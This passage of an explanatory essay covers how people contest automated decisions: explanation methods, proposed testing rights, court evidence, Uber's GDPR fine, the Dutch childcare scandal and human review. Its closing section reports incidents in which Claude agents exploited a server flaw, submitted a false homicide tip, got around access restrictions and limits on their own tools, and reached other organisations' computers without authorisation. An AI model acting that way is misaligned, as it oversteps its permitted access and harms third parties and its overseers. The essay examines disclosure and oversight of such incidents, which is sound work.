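Here y = 1 means the applicant would repay, x is her true features, p(x) is the real share of people with those features who repay, and τ is the lender's threshold. The lender doesn't know p and can't be certain of x, so it uses the model's estimate p̂ and the features on file, x̃.

A decision can be judged by whether it was correct given the features or by how it turned out, and the two can differ, as when a well-paid borrower unexpectedly loses her job. Both tests measure the lender against its own standards. An applicant who thinks the threshold itself is unfair, or that the model discriminates, has an ethical objection, which Freiesleben and colleagues leave to others.

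Many researchers have hoped that people could find errors by comparing explanations with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues tried this on a German credit dataset. Their model refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted the same applicant asking for 1,382. LIME also showed a larger loan counting in the applicant's favour. This was the most extreme case they found, and the model was right only 68% of the time, less than the 70% it would have achieved by approving everybody.

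Asking for slightly more money shouldn't make someone a better risk, so the model has made a mistake. But the counterfactual doesn't show whether the mistake was refusing the smaller request or accepting the larger one.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict can leave the original decision correct. In a version of their counterexample, each applicant has one feature, x, between 0 and 1, which equals the fraction of people with that value who repay. The lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 0.5. For people with x below 0.5, the model's estimate is twice the true chance. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused, while someone at 0.26 gets 0.52 and a loan. The refused applicant could fairly complain that the lender treated two similar people differently. But her real chance of repaying is 20%, so the refusal was correct, and the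 error was approving the applicant at 0.26.

A LIME weight with the wrong sign shows even less. If LIME fits the model closely enough, the weight shows that the model's estimate is wrong for some nearby case, but the error may not affect any decision. For example, a model might give someone a 90% chance of repaying when the real figure is 55%, but a lender that approves anyone above 50% would still be right to approve the loan.

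The table sets out the levels, from the strongest reason for reversal to the weakest:

| What is wrong | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|
| The decision, judged by the true outcome | Relevant facts that the model never considered |
| The decision, given the person's features | False records, or equally good models that disagree |
| The decision about some similar person | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
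| The estimate for some similar person | A LIME weight that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

Despite these results, an explanation too weak to reverse a decision may still be enough to trigger a review. A lender that learns it would have approved the larger request has good reason to look at the smaller one again. But most models make a mistake about somebody similar to the applicant, so a lender that reviewed every such conflict might have to review most of its refusals. The results don't apply to Kenji's objection that the employer must not consider race, however well race predicts performance.

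### Evidence that should reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of stronger evidence. One comes from predictive multiplicity, the problem that equally accurate models can disagree about the same person. Suppose a lender trains 100 models by the same process, varying only choices that it has no good reason to make one way or the other. If 30 would approve the applicant and 70 would refuse her, then a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. It has a 70% chance if she should get the loan and a 30% chance if she shouldn't. In general,

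chance of error ≥ min(share of models that approve her, share that refuse her)

The lender can estimate this without knowing the right answer. But the lower limit can never exceed 50%, so it can't show on its own that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. In the example, most of the models produce a refusal. Agreement doesn't prove that a decision is right either, since all 100 models may have learned the same mistake. A split among the models is therefore a better reason to review the case than to reverse the decision.

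An applicant has much stronger evidence against a decision if she can show that it relied on a false record. If she proves that her income is normal and the model then scores her at 0.65, the lender can keep refusing her only by doubting the model it uses for everyone else.

The third kind is a relevant fact that the model did not use. For example, a student accused of cheating can produce dated drafts of her essay. The hypothetical applicant's low income figure might be accurate, but she might have signed a contract for a better-paid job that starts next month. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the philosophical principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. In practice, the lender's model has no place to enter a future job, so the applicant has to argue that the contract makes her a good risk, and somebody at the bank has to judge the argument.

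They recommend that deployers show people the data used about them, report how much equally good models disagree, and accept additional evidence. They think the EU's right to contest automated decisions arguably requires this already.

### Letting people question the model

Freiesleben and colleagues would also let people test different inputs on the model. Huang and Grote make a similar proposal, in which the affected person chooses a limited number of queries. Behm could have tested whether he would have got an interview with a better personality score, and then whether he would have got one if he were of another race. The employer could no longer choose only the counterfactuals that suited it.

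The number of queries has to be limited because someone with unlimited queries could reconstruct the model or work out private facts about other people. A person who asks the wrong questions may therefore run out of queries before she finds anything. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with a headache who knows her own life but not which part of it is causing the pain. A good doctor knows what to ask, and they suggest that a case worker who has seen many contested decisions could help her choose her questions in the same way. That would cost far more than generating a counterfactual, and they leave open how much would be too much.

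*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes a legal right to test the system that made a decision. Anyone who receives an unfavourable decision could request a test within 30 days and then submit up to 50 altered copies of their file. The deployer would have to run them on the version of the model that made the decision. If it hadn't kept that version, the law would presume in the person's favour. The person would have grounds for appeal if an irrelevant change reversed the decision or moved them by more than 15 places in a ranking of 100.

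Stewart imagines Maria, a 58-year-old engineer who applies for a job. A hiring program gives her a score of 0.42, and she needs 0.60. Her score rises to 0.71 if her graduation year is changed from 1991 to 2011, or to 0.69 if newer technologies replace the older ones on her CV. The employer would then have to explain why these changes should matter.

The first result strongly suggests that the program penalises age. The second is weaker, because an employer may have good reason to prefer someone who knows the newer tools. Stewart accepts that people will disagree about which changes are irrelevant, and would leave the decision to whoever hears the appeal.

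A dishonest company could also program its system to recognise test queries and behave well only on those, as carmakers did with emissions tests. Stewart proposes that regulators run their own unannounced tests. In the invented lending case, the applicant would need only one query. She would enter her real income, see a score of 0.65, and send the result to the lender with her payslips.

### Evidence in court

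Stewart's case for this right rests on the idea that explanation addresses only one of five obstacles to contesting a decision:

1. The person doesn't know why the deployer decided against her.
2. She has an explanation but no evidence with which to check it.
3. She has evidence but nowhere to take it.
4. She can appeal, but the reviewers follow no clear standards.
5. She wins, and nothing changes.

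Catherine Taylor was close to the fifth position because the screening firm that had confused her with someone of the same name said it could not change its sources.

To see how much the second obstacle matters, Stewart collected 168 disputes over automated decisions and recorded whether the challengers had obtained evidence about the system. Stewart counted a challenge as successful if it ended in a settlement of at least $50,000, a judgment, a court order or a regulator's finding against the deployer.

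| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among resolved cases, challenges succeeded in 93% of those where the challenger had some access to evidence and 9% of those where the challenger had none. The quality of the deployer's explanation seemed to make no difference. Challengers with evidence won over 90% of the time whether the explanation was detailed, vague or missing. Four challengers received detailed explanations but no evidence, and all four lost.

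The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission won $365,000 from the tutoring company iTutorGroup because it could compare results across applicants and show that the hiring software rejected older people. By contrast, when a Wisconsin court considered a COMPAS score in sentencing Eric Loomis, he could not see how the tool had weighed his answers. The state's supreme court allowed the tool's use in 2016.

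Stewart acknowledges that these figures don't show that evidence causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and people with strong cases may be more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. The sample also includes only people who had already decided to challenge a decision, so it can't show whether explanations help people realise they have a case.

Stewart also classified every case alone. The paper's text describes three failed challenges, against Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, as supported by evidence, but its case list records them as having none. One case counted as a successful challenge is Amazon's decision to drop a hiring tool after an internal audit. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, though the finding that people with evidence do better is unsurprising.

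All six challengers in the cases about online platforms lost, including those in *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Twitter v. Taamneh*, where relatives of people killed in terrorist attacks sued over the platforms' handling of extremist content. Stewart classifies all six as having full access to evidence. On Stewart's account, they lost because Section 230, a US law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so evidence is necessary but not sufficient for a successful challenge.

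This classification is doubtful. *Gonzalez* and *Taamneh* reached the Supreme Court on motions to dismiss, which courts usually decide before plaintiffs can obtain a company's internal documents. The Court also didn't decide either case on Section 230. In *Taamneh* it held that the plaintiffs' allegations, even if true, did not amount to aiding terrorism, and it sent *Gonzalez* back to a lower court in light of that ruling. The two cases do support the narrower point that evidence is useless to someone whose complaint the law doesn't recognise.

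### People who tried to contest decisions

For *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (2024), Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues interviewed people seeking land near Chennai, India, or affordable housing near Boston, and the officials, lawyers and charity workers they dealt with. Officials decided these cases without algorithms, so the study shows what people face even when a person makes the decision.

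One woman near Boston, an immigrant from El Salvador, appealed after the housing authority denied her priority status. She won, but told the researchers, "I still don't understand actually why we were denied." Her case manager understood the denial and guided her through the appeal. She had been reluctant to appeal because she was grateful to be in the country and didn't want to cause trouble.

She held the authority to account without understanding its decision, although the argument for explanation usually joins the two. Vredenburgh's proposal for free advisers would allow much the same. In Rubel and colleagues' terms, she regained some practical agency but little cognitive agency, since she still didn't know why the authority had refused her. An explanation written for her might have given her more cognitive agency, but it probably would not have won the appeal on its own.

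Other applicants lacked time as much as information. People near Boston generally had ten days to answer the housing authority's letters, which is difficult for someone with no stable home. Near Chennai, applicants lost income whenever they travelled to a government office, and officials sometimes claimed never to have received their applications. Charity workers eased these burdens by following up on applications. They also knew the rules, and one case manager near Boston noticed that the authority was asking a client for information that state regulations did not require.

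People with more education also want help. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes to tourists, many of them with backgrounds in computing, engineering or law. Each read a fictional letter from their city that accused them of letting their home illegally and warned of a possible fine of up to €21,750. They then saw how an AI system had helped flag their home, including a SHAP-style explanation. Participants wanted to talk to officials or outside advisers to make sense of this information. They also wanted help contesting the decision and to know who was responsible for it. Because the accusation was fictional, the interviews show what people think they would need but not whether it would work.

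Advisers need information of their own. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025), in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, argue that developers usually design explanations for decision-makers, and that affected people also need to know their legal rights. They cite a study of public defenders who struggled to build a case against forensic software even when they had evaluations of its performance. *Humans in the Contestability Loop* (2026) describes an interface, developed with social counsellors, for advisers to understand and contest the outputs of a system that detects welfare fraud.

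An appeal also has to let people supply facts that the system overlooked. According to *AppealMod* (2023), most social media platforms' appeal forms have no space for users to explain themselves, and some users compare appealing to "speaking into a void". When researchers added such a space in an experiment, participants used it to defend their behaviour, supply context and question the rules. The design of the appeal did not affect how fair participants thought the process was. But the cases were imaginary and no appeal could change the result, so the experiment can't show how people would react to an appeal that could change a real decision.

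Institutions could do more of this work themselves. *Contestability on the Margins*, which draws on the interviews near Chennai and Boston, suggests that algorithms could prompt for more information when a case is close to the threshold. That would not have helped the invented applicant, whose mistaken score of 0.40 was far below the threshold of 0.62. If the lender had asked her to confirm her recorded income before deciding, she could have corrected it in a minute, without an appeal.

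Checking the facts first helps only when the decision-maker wants to get them right. In one village near Chennai, residents said that a local leader had moved them down the list for government housing because they hadn't supported him in an election. A better explanation would not have protected them from him. Charity workers could go with people in this position to meetings with officials and provide letters in which several families made their request together.

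## Do legal duties and human review work in practice?

European law now promises many people an explanation of an automated decision and a human review of it. Whether this helps them depends partly on how good the explanation methods are and partly on what regulators and reviewers do.

### What legal experts made of the explanations

In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues asked experts on EU data protection law to judge explanations of a refused loan. They contacted about thirty people, nine of whom completed a questionnaire in the role of a bank's legal adviser, and also held six interviews. The imaginary bank's model combined many decision trees and was right in 81.5% of test cases.

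Every participant saw a SHAP summary of the whole model and two of three explanations of the individual refusal. These were SHAP attributions, counterfactuals from DiCE, and the output of LORE, a method that gives one rule that led to the refusal and another that would have led to approval. The experts judged them as follows:

| Explanation | Gives the reasons for the decision? | Helps the customer contest it? | Helps her check that it was lawful and fair? |
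|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, whole model | No | No | No |
| SHAP, one refusal | No, by a small majority | Evenly split | No |
| DiCE | Divided | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | No | No, or undecided | Divided |

One participant thought a DiCE explanation would please a customer by showing her how to improve her chances, but could not see how it would help anyone detect discrimination. Another said that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation", as the woman near Boston did when she appealed to the housing authority. Participants gave nearly the same answers about a customer whom the model had rightly rated as risky and one whom it had rated wrongly.

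Nine people are a small sample, and only four of them judged LORE. They also saw charts and tables taken almost directly from the software. One interviewee called this output a good intermediate stage before a final product. A bank could turn a SHAP chart into a readable letter, but its readers would still not learn why the bank counts a given fact against people, or whether the law allows it to. State and colleagues conclude that they cannot say that any of the methods complies with the GDPR.

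### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues tried to rank the methods. They rated ten of them from 1 to 5 on qualities such as faithfulness and stability, then weighted the ratings by what they took each article of the AI Act to require. For Article 86, which gives affected people a right to an explanation, the score is a plain average of three parts, each between 0 and 1:

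score = (faithfulness + robustness + simplicity) / 3

Robustness combines stability with resistance to manipulation, and stability counts twice as much because they read Article 86 as only partly requiring the other. Their ratings give these results for the four methods explained earlier:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
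| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP's lead depends on generous marks. It gets 4 out of 5 for stability, although Hwang and colleagues found that its top-ranked feature can change from run to run. It also gets 4 for resisting manipulation, although researchers have built models that hide their discrimination from it. If both marks were 2, SHAP's robustness would be 0.40 and its score 0.67, slightly behind anchors. Sovrano and colleagues tested whether changing the legal weights would alter the ranking, and it didn't, but they did not test changes to the ratings. (ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers then revised every one.)

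Sovrano and colleagues warn that the scores are not proof of compliance. There is no pass mark, so a lender that uses SHAP cannot tell whether a score of 0.80 would satisfy a court. SHAP has the highest overall score for every legal article they considered. Other popular methods, such as Anchors, LIME and counterfactuals, can't be used for the technical file that providers must prepare, because they explain one case at a time and the file has to describe the whole system. For affected people, Sovrano and colleagues suggest adding counterfactuals or simple rules to the SHAP results.

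### Compliance on paper

Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber reviewed the research that tries to connect explanation methods with the law and found that most of it fails to do so, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). In 2024, they and other colleagues had compared the methods with several areas of European law. Each area required different qualities, and the methods fell short, especially in showing that an explanation was correct.

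Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that technical explanations often create a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally meets its duty of transparency but the customer learns nothing she can act on. Explanation methods were designed for developers looking for faults, and he cites studies in which lawyers who saw the output did not know how to interpret it.

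Górski's alternative, which he calls justifiable AI, relies on an old distinction between how somebody reaches a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge, for example, has to state the facts, the law and the reasoning that connects them, but doesn't have to describe what went on in her mind. A Polish judge who consults an expert is not bound by the expert's opinion and can't justify her judgment just by saying that the expert decided. Górski thinks a bank that buys a credit score should be in the same position. If it refuses a customer credit, it should tell them which facts mattered, which legal and contractual rules applied, and how these led to the refusal.

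This would give applicants much of what Vredenburgh thinks they are owed. But a bank could write an excellent justification for a decision that its model made on other grounds. The language models that turned down loan applicants produced similar explanations, which mentioned debt but left out the fact that had changed the result. The CJEU's ruling in Dun & Bradstreet guards against this by requiring an account of the procedure "actually applied". So a justification has to be based on a faithful account of how the decision was made.

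Górski argues mainly from the law, other people's surveys of banks and his own experience of building such systems. He does not examine the letters that customers receive, so it remains unknown how common the fiction is. The credit directive he mostly discusses is too new to have much of a record.

### Uber's suspended drivers

Uber received the largest penalty so far for leaving decisions to software. Between 2018 and 2022, its systems monitored how drivers drove and how passengers rated them. If the software detected possible fraud, such as a needless detour to raise the fare, it suspended the driver's account. Low ratings also led to suspension, and persistently low ratings to permanent removal. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

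In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 drivers. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority took charge. It began investigating in April 2021, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. As CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) recounts, that one complaint has led to three fines:

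| Decision | Fine | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | €10 million | Failing to inform drivers properly |
| July 2024 | €290 million | Sending drivers' data outside the EU |
| August 2026 | €824,990,000 | Automated deactivations, and too little information about them |

The Dutch regulator's 825 million euro fine against Uber over automated driver blocking is the second-largest under the GDPR. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the fine equals about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, a little under half of the legal maximum.

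Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it strongly disagreed with the decision. According to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, Uber also said that its current policies include human review, that drivers can contest suspensions, and that it no longer deactivates accounts permanently by automated means alone. The fine, however, is for what Uber did up to 2022. Uber has appealed, and there was still no final court decision on 8 October 2026, the date of the European Data Protection Board's official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. According to the summary, Uber has stopped the violations.

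The Dutch authority found that Uber had neither explained the suspensions adequately nor had a person review them, but it emphasised the lack of review. The CNIL refers to a "complete absence of human intervention", and Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said: "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." Rijo goes too far in calling that absence "the entire case", because the authority also penalised Uber for telling drivers too little, and the published summaries do not divide the fine between the two faults.

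Still, a good explanation would not have made the suspensions lawful, because software alone would still have made them. It also would have done little for a driver suspended for taking a detour around a closed road, who needed somebody at Uber to look at the map and reactivate his account. The missing information caused a different harm, because drivers who don't know that software suspended them have no reason to suspect that they can demand a review by a person.

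Token approval by an employee would not have solved Uber's problem. In April 2023, in a separate case brought by drivers from Britain and Portugal, Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the fraud findings, but it did not persuade the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that the staff's involvement had been more than symbolic.

The French drivers waited six years from their complaint to the third decision. The fine goes to the Dutch state, so drivers who want compensation for lost income have to claim it separately.

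### New York's missing audits

New York City's law on hiring tools requires published audits and notices to candidates, and relies on publicity more than on penalties. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. It covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs does. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might believe that its recruiters have enough discretion to fall outside the law, or might be ignoring it. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance, because an outsider can't tell these cases apart.

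Enforcement has not cleared up the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The department mostly waited for complaints and had received two in about two years. Staff on the city's helpline sent three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the wrong place.

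Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law. A candidate who never received a notice doesn't know that a tool rejected her, so the less an employer discloses, the less likely it is to receive a complaint. The penalties are also small, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. An employer worried about what an audit might reveal could reasonably prefer to risk a fine.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

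The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Many had to repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Families lost their homes and went into debt. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

From 2013 the authority used a risk model trained on past cases to select applications for checking. One of its features was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), an official had to review each high-scoring application but received no information about why the score was high, and so had little to go on except the score itself. Górski cites research according to which officials followed the results because the "computer said so".

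Officials' strict interpretation of the law also contributed to the harm. A small error could cost a family its whole benefit, and the country's highest administrative court upheld this interpretation until October 2019. One of the best-known groups of victims came under suspicion without any need for a score, because officials were investigating their childminding agency. A better model would have flagged fewer innocent parents, but those it flagged would have faced the same punishment.

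People outside the tax authority exposed the error over several years. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, noticed that many clients of one agency had lost their benefits in the same way. In 2017 the national ombudsman examined the treatment of about 230 of these families and found it unfair. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws obtained internal documents, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions. When parents finally received their own files, officials had blacked out much of the text. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority established that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory.

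None of this began with an explanation of a score, and most parents did not know a score existed. A truthful explanation might well have helped, because a letter listing nationality among the reasons would have been strong evidence of discrimination. But an authority that blacked out parents' files was unlikely to send such a letter unless forced. The lawyer and the journalists could compare many cases, which no single parent could do, and the regulator could demand the data.

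### Do reviewers change wrong decisions?

Laboratory studies suggest that people often follow bad advice from automated systems, but participants in experiments lack the training, colleagues and files that office staff have. Evidence from real offices is mixed.

The most encouraging evidence on human review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect see a risk score and decide whether to open an investigation. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported that a software fault had caused the system to display wrong scores for some calls. Staff could not see the correct scores, but they were less likely to follow the system when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. They had other information to judge by, including what the caller had told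 them.

From 2014, Poland's job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result but did so in fewer than 1% of cases. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, linked this to a lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Few changes would be needed if the program were nearly always right, but if it put even 5% of people in the wrong group, staff corrected at most a fifth of its mistakes.

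Some human reviews are too quick to count as reviews. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program had already flagged the claims because the treatment was not on an approved list for the diagnosis. Cigna disputed the report and said that the process sped up routine payments. Reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but it would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each, which would eliminate much of the saving from automation.

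Reviewers can also change too much. Suppose a system is wrong in a share e of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share c of its wrong outputs and spoils a share s of its right ones. The error rate after review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

If a system is wrong 10% of the time and a human reviewer corrects half of its mistakes but wrongly changes 5% of its correct outputs, the final error rate is 5% + 4.5% = 9.5%, only slightly lower than without review. If the reviewer wrongly changes 6% of the correct outputs, the error rate rises to 10.4%, which is worse than without review.

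Evidence from American bail decisions suggests that human review can make automated decisions worse. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation about whether to release defendants before trial. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. The other 10% did better, so some judges were able to improve on its recommendations.

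The number of overruled decisions is therefore a poor measure of whether review works. A regulator would learn more by planting known errors among the real outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports already test their screeners this way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. The AI Act requires deployers to choose competent reviewers with real authority, but such a test would show whether the reviewers also have enough time and information. The Polish staff would probably have failed the test, and the cause would have been easy to find.

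### When no single firm has the records

To explain or review an automated decision, someone has to be able to reconstruct it. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Piernot and Jankov, November 2026) argues that the organisation that has to explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence. A lender may buy data from one company, run it through another's software, and rely on a model that a third hosts and a fourth trained. Each has part of the record, and trade secrecy or poor communication can keep them from sharing it.

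Piernot points out that companies often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not what happened in between. The log may omit:

- the version of the model
- the instructions, or prompt, that the software sent to it
- any documents it retrieved
- the settings and thresholds in force
- whatever the software did to the output afterwards

Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.62 and refuses an applicant who scores 0.60. When she complains four months later, the lender runs her file again and gets 0.64. The supplier may have updated its model, or somebody may have corrected a record or changed a setting. Unless the log includes the model version and the settings, the lender can't tell whether the refusal was a mistake at the time. It also can't explain the refusal honestly, because any explanation it produces now would describe a different system.

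A complete record becomes less likely as more companies are involved, even if each is fairly careful. If five companies each have a 90% chance of keeping what they should, and their failures are independent, the chance of a complete record is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%. Records may also be deleted before anyone complains. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise, but the French drivers complained in 2020 about events dating back to 2018.

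Deployers can deal with much of this in their contracts by requiring suppliers to label each model version, announce changes and keep old versions available for a set time. A large bank can insist on such terms, but a small landlord or employer usually has to accept whatever the supplier offers, which is a good reason to put the duty on the supplier. Stewart proposes that the law should presume in the person's favour if the old version is gone. This would give deployers a reason to make sure old versions are preserved, but it would be hard on a small firm whose supplier deleted the model without asking.

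### A false tip to the police

AI agents make the problem of records worse, because they can affect people who have never dealt with the company that runs them. A test of how well developers disclose this came in October 2026 with Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, reported four kinds of behaviour:

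- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on its own tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a site that collects tips about unsolved murders, it filled in and submitted the form for a real case. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), it wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and left the name and contact fields blank. The site marked the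 tip as spam and never forwarded it to the Philadelphia police.

Philadelphia police knew nothing about the false homicide tip that Anthropic's AI had sent them until the company told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Anthropic itself took more than two months to discover the tip, Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*.

Disclosure had some effect. Anthropic notified every agency involved, briefed the White House and published an unflattering account. The police could then find the tip in their records. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations and said it was changing how it trains its models.

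But a spam filter, rather than disclosure, prevented the harm. If a detective had received the tip and questioned someone who matched a description, that person could not have asked for an explanation or a review, because nobody in Philadelphia knew that a machine had written the tip. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". Outsiders can't easily check this because the company did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

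A company may also not know what it has to disclose. In July, Anthropic reported three serious incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, including those of a fourth incident from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff found these in August while gathering material to share with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

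A legal deadline for reporting would not have helped much in Philadelphia. EU data protection law, for example, gives companies 72 hours after learning of a data breach to report it to the regulator, but most of the 81 days passed before Anthropic knew there was anything to report. To shorten that delay, a developer has to check what its agents, while running, send to real websites, or keep them off those websites, as Anthropic has now done for its internal evaluations.
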